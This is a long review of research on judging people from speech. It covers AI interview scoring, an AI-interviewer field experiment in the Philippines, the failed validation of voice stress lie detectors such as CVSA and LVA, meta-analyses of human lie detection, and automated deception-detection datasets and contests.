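Museum visitors who heard a pitch thought more highly of the speaker's intellect, yet vocal measurements did not help software predict measured ability once it had the words. The two findings are compatible, because the visitors' experiment concerned average ratings and the software was used to tell individuals apart. But together they suggest that listeners are impressed by something in a voice that has little to do with the speaker's ability.

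Hickman, Tay and Woo found that scores from word-based models trained on observers' ratings of intellect agreed better with other measures and outcomes than the ratings did. Karelaia and Hogarth's work on judgment would predict this, since a model applies the observers' rule more consistently than the observers do. However, the scores had limited discriminant validity, so they may also reflect other qualities.

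Other researchers have begun to train interview software on tested ability instead of interviewers' impressions. *AVI-Personality* (2026) pairs recorded interviews with a 100-item personality questionnaire and a 28-item reasoning test. *Better job application systems* (2025) describes a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews, and recommends using validated labels and behaviour that is hard for applicants to fake.

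### Software that conducts the interview

Some employers now use AI voice agents to conduct interviews, which is a different task from scoring them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose.

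The agent told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It used the recruiters' interview guide, which covers up to 14 topics, including work experience, career goals and willingness to commute. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

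| Share of all applicants in each group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. Most recruiters had expected AI interviews to be worse. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026), Jabarian says the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

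Jabarian and Henkel attribute the difference to the agent's consistency. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The agent also had more exchanges with applicants, and in the recruiters' interviews, applicants who had more exchanges were more likely to get an offer.

Recruiters may also have been more lenient when reviewing the agent's interviews than when judging people they had interviewed themselves. They gave the agent's applicants higher interview scores. But leniency alone should have led to weaker hires who left sooner, and among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1 per cent of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5 per cent of those interviewed by recruiters.

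About 5 per cent of the AI agent's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent had technical problems. The results come from only one firm, which was filling one type of entry-level job in one country.

### Why the experiment is no evidence for reading tone

These results do not show that AI can tell from a voice who will make a good employee. The agent did not evaluate anyone, and it had little access to tone because a speech recogniser turned each answer into text before the language model received it.

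The recruiters who made the decisions could listen to recordings, and voices may well have influenced them. They assessed, among other things, how well applicants communicated in English. But they had also heard the applicants they interviewed themselves, so access to the voice does not explain why one group did better. Jabarian and Henkel explain the difference by the content of the transcripts, such as the number of topics and the richness of the applicants' vocabulary.

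Testing whether tone helps recruiters would require a different experiment. Some recruiters would hear each recording while others read only the transcript, and researchers would then compare how well the people each group chose did the job. If the recruiters who heard the recordings chose better workers, the voice would have helped, but the reason might be accent and clarity rather than anything about character.

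*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, distinguishes the quality of a conversation from the validity of the selection that follows. An AI agent can converse fluently while asking irrelevant questions or rewarding a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

### Applicants who exaggerate

Job applicants may exaggerate more when they believe that software will judge them. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, reports a study of hundreds of online job seekers who recorded answers to interview questions. Melancon (2026) describes the study in a university article, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* Candidates who knew that an AI would evaluate them admitted to considerably more exaggeration than those who expected a human evaluator, and the researchers' analysis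 of the videos supported this. Many said they had to exaggerate because they did not know the system's criteria.

The AI scorer rated candidates who exaggerated their qualifications as highly as those who honestly claimed the same ones. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed authentic. Because the evaluators could judge the words and the face as well as the voice, this result does not show that people can hear exaggeration in the voice.

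Telling candidates more about the system solved much of the problem. The researchers told one group that the AI would look at their facial expressions, keywords and how positive their words were, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. These candidates behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator.

The two experiments are compatible because applicants in the Philippines were told by the agent that a person would judge them, whereas Lakhiwal's candidates expected a machine to do it. If candidates change how they speak because they think software is scoring their delivery for confidence, the relationship between their voice and their ability may no longer match that in the recordings used to train the software.

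### What vendors say they score

Vendors tend to list the qualities they measure more prominently than the information they use. In an undated document, HireVue says it can assess qualities including the Big Five traits, cognitive ability, emotional intelligence, composure and compassion. The company sells game-based tests as well as interviews, so some scores may not come from speech.

Such labels can give the wrong idea of what the software does. In the study by Liff and colleagues, the composure score came from a transcript, although the name suggests a measure of how steady the voice is. An applicant with a shaking voice could get a high score for giving a good account of a stressful day at work.

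In June 2026 the company, which now writes its name as Hirevue (2026), launched an AI Interviewer that it describes as voice-based. This means that applicants talk to the product, not necessarily that the software scores how they sound. Employers considering such a product need to ask whether its scores depend on the sound of the voice, and what outcome the vendor has tested them against. Evidence from interviews with fixed, recorded questions may not apply to an interviewer that chooses its own follow-up questions.

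## Voice stress devices sold as lie detectors

Police forces were buying voice devices sold as lie detectors decades before employers could buy software to score interviews. In most independent tests, these devices have distinguished lies from truth no better than guessing. The makers sell the method, known as voice stress analysis, as a cheaper and quicker alternative to the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate and sweating during questioning. A voice device needs only a microphone, so police can also use it over the telephone or on old recordings.

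### A tremor that stress is supposed to remove

In 1971 the physiologist Olof Lippold described microtremors, tiny oscillations in muscles that a person is deliberately contracting. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) describes how inventors turned this finding into a method of lie detection. An early device, the Psychological Stress Evaluator, was sold in the 1970s. In 1988 a private company, the National Institute for Truth Verification (NITV), released a successor, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA).

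According to NITV, lying causes stress, which suppresses a slight tremor normally present in the muscles that control the vocal folds. The voice then loses a small, inaudible variation in frequency, and the device shows this loss on a chart of each short answer. Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* that examiners read a triangular chart as a sign that the speaker is calm and a squarer one as "blocking", the sign of stress.

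Stress alone does not prove a lie, so the examiner compares answers to three kinds of question. Some concern the crime, some are harmless, and some are ones the examiner has told the person to answer with a lie, such as denying ever having broken the speed limit. Someone lying about the crime should show more stress on the questions about it than on the instructed lies, and an honest person should show less.

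Stress is an unreliable sign of lying, because people can lie calmly, especially about trivial things, and honest people may be frightened. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* gives the example of a truthful claimant who is afraid of losing their benefits. US Air Force researchers reported in 2002 that the Psychological Stress Evaluator and one other device could recognise stress in a voice. But they did not have enough evidence to say that either detected lying, because the stress of lying is hard to distinguish from anger or fear.

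Stress tends to raise pitch, but this does not show that it makes a tremor disappear. Hollien and colleagues cite studies from 1976 and 1981 as evidence that the muscles of the larynx have no such tremor. Even if they had one, it would probably have little effect on airflow, because the larynx has many small muscles that pull together one moment and against each other the next.

It is also unclear what the chart shows. NITV's manual does not define the chart's vertical axis, and an abrupt start to a word, or certain vowels and consonants, can produce blocking in a calm voice. In one study that Damphousse and colleagues review, the CVSA's stress scores were unrelated to speakers' blood pressure or levels of two stress hormones.

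### Layered Voice Analysis

The CVSA's main rival, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), comes from the Israeli company Nemesysco. Its American distributor said that it applied 8,000 mathematical algorithms to 129 voice frequencies, but did not publish the method. While the CVSA only indicates stress, LVA supposedly identifies the cause. It produces scores for deception and for states such as anxiety, uncertainty and sexual arousal, and it analyses ordinary conversation instead of answers to a fixed list of questions. The distributor claimed a success rate of nearly 100 per cent when experts used it, but cited no studies.

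Two Swedish phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, examined Nemesysco's patents in a 2007 journal article. According to *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a post on the British blog Ministry of Truth, they argued that the software samples and filters the sound so crudely that it discards most of the useful information in speech. It then counts two arbitrary kinds of pattern, which are largely by-products of digitising the sound, and does some simple statistics on the counts. *Lie Detector Charlatans* (Schneier, 2009) quotes them as saying that the methods behind the program "have no scientific validity". The journal's publisher took the article off its website after Nemesysco's founder complained.

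Even a crude measurement might correlate with lying, and only a test on people known to be lying or telling the truth can show whether LVA's does.

### Lies under pressure in the laboratory

A 2003 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found little or no scientific basis for using the CVSA or similar instruments instead of the polygraph. But many of the early experiments used trivial lies, such as denying having seen a particular number, and the devices' makers objected that people with nothing to lose feel no stress.

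Hollien and colleagues tried to make volunteers lie under real pressure. They recruited people with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control and had them argue the opposite as convincingly as they could. The volunteers believed that friends or peers would see them do it, and in some conditions they also expected electric shocks as strong as they could tolerate. The researchers measured stress by skin conductance, pulse and two questionnaires. They kept 48 people whose stress had clearly risen, by 141 per cent on average. This selection favoured a device meant to detect stress.

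The researchers took single syllables from a neutral sentence in the middle of each speech, so the wording could not reveal whether the speaker was lying. Two of the researchers with NITV certificates, three experienced operators sent by the company, and five phoneticians read the charts without knowing which samples were lies.

The company's operators found stress in 65 per cent of the highly stressed lies, but also in 70 per cent of the calm, true statements. The two researchers' figures were 64 and 62 per cent. The standard way to combine such results is a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

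d′ = z(share of lies flagged) − z(share of true statements flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0. A device that flags lies and truths equally often scores 0, however many it flags. Hollien and colleagues set 1 as the minimum score for a useful device, which it could reach, for example, by flagging 69 per cent of lies and 31 per cent of truths. The company's operators scored 0.385 − 0.524, or about −0.14.

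A smaller test used 56 "yes" or "no" answers, most of them from military trainees in a survival course, who faced punishment if interrogators caught them lying. Their heart rates typically reached 140 to 170 beats a minute when they lied, compared with about 50 at rest. NITV's operators flagged 19 per cent of the lies and 45 per cent of the true answers. The result gives no sign that greater fear makes the device work, though there were too few recordings to show that it is reliably wrong.

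In *Stress and Deception in Speech* (2009), Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues also tested LVA on recordings of 24 men and 24 women. It performed at chance level and again flagged many true statements. Those false alarms can't be explained by a laboratory being less stressful than a police interview, because a working stress detector would have flagged hardly anyone if the volunteers had felt too little stress.

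Researchers have sometimes got better results from LVA's raw measurements than from its verdicts. Ministry of Truth quotes a 2009 study in which the built-in deception score was no better than chance, but three of the underlying measurements differed between liars and truth-tellers. After the verdicts of an earlier version failed in a 2003 test, the researchers fitted new formulas to its measurements. They warned that this biased the results towards success, and that only testing on new recordings could show whether the formulas worked.

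### Arrestees and urine tests

The best-known field test took place in the Oklahoma County jail in 2006, with funding from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Damphousse and colleagues asked 319 recently arrested men, who had a reason to lie, whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample, which the researchers used to check his answers.

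The interviewers had taken each company's training course, and both companies approved the questions. The team used the CVSA for the first part of the study and LVA for the second. The researchers and company experts then judged the output without seeing the urine results.

Averaged over the five drugs, the researchers' readings caught 15 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the true answers. LVA caught 21 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the true answers, while the CVSA caught 8 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. These averages are less stable than the totals for all the answers, because they give as much weight to opiates, for which only two men tested positive, as to marijuana.

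| Device and reader | Lies flagged | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, researchers | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
| CVSA, company expert | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| LVA, researchers | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
| LVA, company experts | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |

The researchers flagged lies two to three times as often as true answers, which is somewhat better than guessing. But the companies' experts, who train others to read the devices' output, flagged true answers more often than lies. They should have found a usable signal if there was one. The researchers had also conducted the interviews, and may have remembered some of the men even though they waited two months before reading the output.

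Even when the researchers used the CVSA, 78 of the 94 answers they flagged as lies were true. The readings were correct for 83 per cent of all answers, but a person who believed every answer would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) puts the devices' accuracy at about 50 per cent when lies and truths are given equal weight, and compares it to flipping a coin.

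The researchers and experts also often disagreed about the same answer. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.43 for the CVSA, depending on the drug, and between 0.10 and 0.35 for LVA. The CVSA expert found about half of the charts unreadable because the recordings were too loud. The microphone recorded nothing unless it was directly in front of the man's mouth, and it distorted the sound if it was too close.

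### Recordings of police interviews

*Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth* (Horvath, McCloughan and colleagues, 2013) compared LVA with ordinary listening, using recordings of 74 suspects, 31 classed as truthful and 43 as deceptive. Two LVA operators correctly judged 48 per cent of the truthful suspects and 25 per cent of the deceptive ones. Three interviewers who only listened to the recordings correctly judged 68 per cent of the truthful suspects and 71 per cent of the deceptive ones.

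This study's weakness is that the researchers relied on polygraph results to decide who was lying. However, the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"*, points out that 18 of the suspects later confessed, so they had lied unless their confessions were false. The LVA operators identified 42 per cent of these suspects as liars, and the listeners 70 per cent. The listeners could also judge what the suspects said, so their success is not evidence that lies are audible in the voice. Horvath and colleagues suggest that police officers who do well with LVA may do so because of their own judgment.

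A 2005 conference paper cited by Damphousse and colleagues had a better result. It reported that five voice stress programs averaged 68 per cent accuracy on recordings from 56 criminal cases, and that experienced users did somewhat better. But old police recordings are a weak test, because the police may be wrong about who lied. Another researcher compared 50 suspects whose lies investigators had confirmed with 50 they considered truthful, and found that CVSA examiners could not tell the two groups apart.

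### How the makers respond

The makers mainly argue that people lying in a laboratory have nothing to fear from being caught. The jail study only partly addresses this objection. The men were under arrest and some of them lied, but the researchers had promised that their answers would not be used against them. Damphousse and colleagues accept that a suspect facing a murder charge would have more at stake. But higher stakes would not obviously help the device, because an innocent suspect would be frightened too.

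Defenders of the devices also argue that the examiners lacked skill or used the wrong procedure. But the companies' own experts did no better than the newcomers in either the jail study or the laboratory test of the CVSA. After the jail study, LVA's distributor objected that the interviewers had asked questions too quickly and had made the men answer in unnatural full sentences. Yet the distributor's own trainer had insisted on full sentences and had written of the plan, "It should work!" A device is almost impossible to test if the company behind it can approve a procedure and then reject it when the device fails.

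NITV also questions its critics' motives. Walker reports in *A Guilty Voice*, an article that draws on a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation, that the company attributes the negative research to the polygraph industry. The two industries are rivals, and some of the early tests came from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute. But the jail researchers were not polygraph examiners, and the company's own operators read the charts in the Florida laboratory. A co-author of a 2012 study that NITV cites in its favour ran the association of CVSA examiners.

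### Telling the truth to a machine that doesn't work

A voice stress device can prompt suspects to confess even if it measures nothing, because people answer more honestly when they believe a machine can check their answers. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. Police officers often cite confessions as evidence that the devices work, but confessions don't show that the devices can detect lies.

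The jail study found signs of this. Of the 215 men who tested positive for at least one drug, 30 (14 per cent) had denied any recent use. In a 2003 survey at the same jail that used no voice device, 49 of the 122 who tested positive (40 per cent) had denied it. The share of users who lied fell from 33 per cent without the device to 11 per cent with it for marijuana, but only from 52 to 46 per cent for cocaine.

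The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers did not randomly assign men to be interviewed with or without a device. The two groups were arrested more than two years apart, and the earlier interviews were longer and took place in a hallway. It is also unclear what the men believed about the software. Damphousse and colleagues say they did not tell the men that it tested for deception, although many of the men called it a lie detector. The National Institute of Justice says the men were told. Both groups knew that a urine test would follow, so any effect of the device would have been in addition to the effect of expecting that test.

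A better experiment would randomly assign people to a real device, a fake one or none. If the real and fake devices reduced lying equally, the benefit would come only from people's belief that the device works, and a police force could get the same benefit from a fake. The benefit might not last, because it depends on people not knowing how poorly the devices perform.

The same bluff can make an innocent person confess. Police in Escondido, California, questioned Michael Crowe about the murder of his 12-year-old sister and told him he had failed a CVSA test. He began to wonder whether he had killed her without remembering it, and falsely confessed. In a 2002 court filing in the resulting lawsuit, NITV's executive director said, "The CVSA is not capable of lie detection." The company said examiners should use it only as an investigative device.

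### The British trial on benefit claimants

Between 2007 and 2010, British local councils tried LVA on telephone calls with people claiming benefits. They combined the software with scripted questions and called the process voice risk analysis. Callers rated low risk could have their claims approved quickly, while those rated high risk had to provide more evidence. The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reports that the trials cost £2.16 million, that the evaluation covered 45,000 calls, and that only five of 23 pilots were judged a success.

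Golding (2009) reported in *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* that in an early pilot at a Nottingham job centre, only 37 per cent of the people first identified as lying had actually lied. Council figures that Ministry of Truth obtained through a freedom of information request look a little better. About 51 per cent of the high-risk claimants whom councils investigated had given false information, compared with about 22 per cent of a sample of low-risk claimants. The 51 per cent may be too high, because councils never checked another 1,390 high-risk claimants, many of whom staff said were obviously genuine. Accuracy also varied widely between trials, with more than 90 per cent of high-risk ratings right in one and fewer than 15 per cent in another.

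The process as a whole therefore picked out some false claims, but this may have had nothing to do with the software. Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, interviewed staff in four areas, who thought the telephone call and the script did most to bring out important information. Staff thought the software's warning beeps were unreliable, and background noise could set the beeps off. Most claimants didn't realise the software was in use, so it can hardly have deterred them from lying. Councils could have measured the software's effect by switching it off for a random half of the calls, but the government did not assess the technology separately.

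The Department for Work and Pensions could not conclude that the method "worked effectively and consistently", and had decided not to use it (*Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011). Some councils kept using it. Southwark, in London, later said that voice analysis had helped it catch, in four months, nearly 4,000 people wrongly claiming council tax discounts. Ministry of Truth could not check this figure, but it found that earlier claims had been inflated. When Harrow estimated its savings, it had counted 132 people who refused the voice test as cheats. Lambeth had reportedly caught nearly 400 fraudsters, but the department's data showed 192 overpaid people, only 29 of whom the system had rated as high risk.

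### Police hiring and California's prisons

American agencies have continued to buy the CVSA, although the Defense Department stopped using it in the mid-2000s. In 2007 NITV claimed more than 1,400 police customers, who at typical prices would have spent over $16 million in total on equipment and training. Walker reports that NITV now claims more than 2,700 on its website, including 270 in California.

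Many agencies now use the CVSA to screen recruits. The *Chronicle* found 26 California agencies that mentioned it in job listings or other documents. Ten said they used it only in hiring, and seven said they had stopped or had never used it. Some said that a bad result never disqualifies anyone. California's prison department gave job applicants 4,706 tests between 2021 and early 2023 before dropping the practice.

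The prisons also used the CVSA to judge prisoners' complaints. In 2017 Raymond Whitall, a prisoner at Salinas Valley State Prison, accused guards of beating him, while the guards said he had hit one of them with his cane. A lieutenant investigating the complaint concluded that Whitall's injuries did not fit the guards' account. An examiner then gave Whitall a six-question CVSA test and judged that he was being deceptive when he denied hitting anyone, and the prison closed its inquiry.

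Lawyers who reviewed complaints at the prison found that staff tested prisoners but not the officers the prisoners accused. Staff dismissed complaints if a prisoner refused the test, and sometimes even when the result indicated the prisoner was truthful. A 2018 memo told staff to stop using the CVSA for such complaints, though the department's internal affairs office could use it for several more years. New rules in 2023 restricted it to investigations of threats against staff, and the department has since said it is drafting regulations to end use of the CVSA entirely.

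## Trained lie detectors and security screening

Voice stress devices rely on a theory about how lying affects the muscles of the larynx. Newer lie detectors don't need such a theory, because researchers give a program recordings of people lying and telling the truth, and it searches for differences between them. This can only work if lying changes how people speak or behave, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much it does.

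### How well people detect lies

*Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and five colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less convincing stories and seemed tenser. Many other signs had little or no link with lying. The vocal differences were small. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (d = 0.21) and sounded more tense (d = 0.26), where d is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Speaking rate, silent pauses and "um"s hardly differed.

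Suppose that lies and truths are equally common and that a cue follows a bell curve of the same width for both. Anyone relying on that cue alone does best by drawing the line halfway between the two averages, which gives

accuracy = Φ(d ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. For pitch this comes to 54 per cent, and for vocal tension to 55 per cent.

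People do about as well as that even when they can observe everything a speaker says and does. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages, typically less than a minute long. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 48 per cent of the lies. Their average d′ was 0.24, far below the value of 1 that Hollien and colleagues set as the minimum for a useful device.

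Judges who watched silent video scored 50.5 per cent, those who only heard the speaker 53.0, and those who did both 54.0. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges did about as well with a written transcript as with a recording. Hearing a speaker therefore helps, probably because it supplies the words.

The pooled studies included 2,842 people whose jobs supposedly made them good at spotting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, experienced judges had no advantage. The best individuals scored about 75 per cent, no higher than luck would produce among so many people.

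People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are too faint. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, tests both explanations with the lens model. It concludes that people rarely rely on the wrong cues (high G in the lens model equation) and that the main limit is the weakness of the cues (low Rₑ). Teaching officers better cues would therefore help little. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at identifying lies. Software that measures the same behaviour faces the same limit, although it can combine faint cues more consistently than people do.

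There is some evidence that serious lies are easier to spot, as the makers of voice stress devices argue. If so, laboratory studies understate people's accuracy. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when liars were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image, rather than money, was at stake. In experiments that varied motivation, judges did slightly better with motivated speakers, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature, though, accuracy was 53.4 per cent for speakers with no special motivation and 53.9 per cent for those who had one.

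Motivation made speakers seem less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 57 per cent of the statements in studies without special motivation and 53 per cent in studies with it. Motivation made speakers look less truthful but did not change how truthful they sounded. A truthful traveller who is desperate to make a good impression may therefore look like a liar.

### How a learned detector is built

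Researchers who work with sound and video share a small stock of recordings labelled as lies or truths. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes five collections that entrants in a recent contest could train on or were tested on.

| Collection | Clips | People | Where the lies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | Court cases, with labels based on the outcome |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | Volunteers describing pictures, who chose whether to lie |
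| Miami University (MU3D) | 320 | 80 | Volunteers told to describe people they liked or disliked, truthfully or not |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 | 26 | Guests playing a bluffing game on an American talk show |
| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | Players on a British comedy game show |

Together they hold 3,490 clips of about 410 people. The Italian emotion collection Emozionalmente has twice as many clips by itself.

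The example system that the contest's organisers gave entrants works like the speech classifiers described earlier, but also uses video. It combines a spectrogram of the sound (a picture of how much energy each frequency contains from moment to moment) with measurements of gaze, facial movements and apparent emotion into a single score. It learns whatever predicts the labels, so if liars in the training clips sat closer to the microphone, it could learn that as readily as a change in pitch.

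### What sound adds to words

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained detectors on the courtroom clips and on the Miami clips, using words, sound, video or all three. They ran the test four times, each time training on three quarters of the clips and testing on the rest. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two types of network. Guessing would score about 50%.

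| Input | Courtroom, recurrent network | Courtroom, convolutional network | Miami, recurrent network | Miami, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 69.4 | 64.5 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| Sound | 68.0 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Video | 75.5 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| All three | 77.1 | 83.5 | 62.3 | 60.4 |

Sound alone gave better results than guessing, but always worse results than words alone. On the Miami clips, adding sound and video to the words lowered both networks' scores by more than three points. Even the sound-only scores may partly reflect the words, because the sound features came from Whisper, a speech recogniser.

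Miah and colleagues tested three large language models on the transcripts, with and without an audio model's written summary of each speaker's pitch, intonation and vocal stress. Accuracy was lower with the summary in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.7 to 67.7 per cent on the courtroom clips. An audio language model given the recordings directly, without any training on lies, scored 66.9 per cent on the courtroom clips and 49.1 per cent on the Miami clips, and adding the transcripts made almost no difference.

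These models date from around 2024, and stronger ones may do better, though not necessarily because of tone of voice. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers of seven audio language models depended mostly on the words, even though the models registered changes in the sound.

The 82.1 per cent for courtroom video stands out in the table. Miah and colleagues attribute it to tiny facial movements that people can't suppress when they lie spontaneously, whereas the Miami volunteers were acting on instructions. The score may instead reflect differences in setting, lighting and camera work between the truthful and deceptive clips, because the courtroom collection includes statements from exonerated prisoners, which count as truthful, and from defendants on crime television. Its 121 clips also come from only 56 people, so a network could learn which faces go with which label,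 a visual form of speaker leakage. Recognising faces doesn't help with the Miami collection, where every volunteer told two truths and two lies, and video scored barely above chance there.

### Scores on unfamiliar recordings

A 2025 contest tested whether detectors work on recordings from other sources. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *SVC 2025* that the organisers supplied the courtroom, Bag-of-Lies and Miami collections for training, and that 21 teams submitted results. The best three scored 62.4, 60.4 and 58.9 per cent in the final round. The second-placed team, Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), say in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* that this round used clips from DOLOS and a sixth collection. They also list both collections among their own training sources, so the final test may not have been entirely new to their system.

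The same team, the runner-up, scored 63.4 per cent in the first round, on Box of Lies. About 82 per cent of the statements in that collection are lies. If the round used all of them, a program that called every statement a lie would have scored almost 19 points higher.

In 2026 the winning team reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, and the next two scored 57.6 and 57.2. Those lower figures overstate how well the detectors worked. The second-placed team's F1 score, which measures performance on only one of the two classes, was 7.7 out of 100, so nearly all its correct answers must have been in the other class. Its detector was probably giving the same answer for almost every clip, and that answer was right a little more than half the time. The winner did better on both measures, but its main innovation was to turn measurements of the face into sentences for a language model to interpret, so its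 success is not evidence about the voice.

Much of the difficulty comes from the training data. A collection of 35 or 56 people contains too few ways of lying for a network to separate the habits of liars in general from those of the individuals recorded. Lin, Mai and colleagues also show that the collections differ in loudness, background noise, lighting and camera angle, any of which can shift a detector's score.

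The datasets also contain different kinds of lies. The panel-show and volunteer recordings have dependable labels, but their lies are staged. Comedians on the show are rewarded for entertaining bluffs and often make true stories sound absurd, and volunteers who lie on instruction have little at stake. Defendants facing prison have much more at stake, but the courtroom dataset marks their statements as "deceptive" when the verdict is guilty. Juries make mistakes, and a guilty person can say many true things in a 28-second clip, so nobody can fully check these labels.

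### Whether software beats human judges

The strongest case for automated lie detection comes from research on words alone. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this research and pooled the results of 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent where lies and truths were equally common, about 20 points higher than people achieve unaided. Software can also process thousands of statements and be retrained on new data. Loconte and colleagues conclude that automated detection is the best alternative available.

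Unaided judgment is easy to beat, however. People who score transcripts against a checklist of features such as sensory detail reach about 70 per cent accuracy. Loconte and colleagues think verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent, because very different methods all reach that range and 25 years of better software has not improved on it. Large language models did 1.2 points worse than simple statistical models, though most researchers had only prompted the language models, and the review covers work published up to March 2025.

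Even 74.4 per cent may overstate how accurate the models would be in practice. Only 24 per cent of them were tested on data from an independent source, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Only 12 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and 42 per cent involved fake reviews. About a quarter of all the reports used the same set of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fakes. A program can score well on this set by learning how the two groups of writers differ, much as the Alzheimer's classifiers learned the background noise.

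Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such differences. They asked people in Germany and elsewhere to write an argument for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its author did not believe the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion was true. In later rounds they recorded beliefs both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument changed people's minds. Models that did well on established deception datasets performed close to chance on these texts, and the usual verbal signs of lying did not correlate meaningfully with the labels. Language models tended to call factually correct arguments honest.

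This is strong evidence that artefacts inflate some earlier scores, but it doesn't prove that lies are undetectable. Arguing for something you doubt is a mild form of deception, common among debaters and lawyers. Someone inventing an alibi has to make up events, and may leave out details that a real memory would supply.

Better data would help settle the matter. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) puts 41 public collections, containing 387,995 statements, into a common format. Each entry gives the original label, a standardized label and a description of how reliable the labels are. Speaker identifiers help researchers avoid having the same person in both the training and test data. Researchers can also train on one collection and test on the other 40 without weeks of preparation.

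The archive holds only text, which is a serious gap for research on the voice. Three quarters of its collections are typed statements, and the rest are transcripts. English accounts for 95.5 per cent of the statements. Borgese and colleagues identified 134 collections and asked 82 researchers for those they could not find online, but only 11 replied and three sent data.

Even if a detector outperformed people, an officer would normally still make the decision, which may waste the advantage. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people were reluctant to follow a fictitious AI model when it was highly confident, particularly when it accused someone of lying, and their caution made them worse at detecting lies. Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, found that human involvement either reduced the software's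 accuracy or made no difference. In other settings, people have relied too much on algorithmic advice. Requiring a human decision therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch the software's mistakes, and may discard some of its correct answers.

### Lie detectors at the border

At least two automated lie detection systems were tried at borders in the 2010s. One was AVATAR, a kiosk on which an animated face questions travellers while sensors record their voices, eyes and posture. Researchers at the University of Arizona built it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They tried it on applicants for a trusted-traveller programme at the Nogales crossing in Arizona, and later at Bucharest airport. Its developers put its accuracy at 60 to 75 per cent, and occasionally as high as 80.

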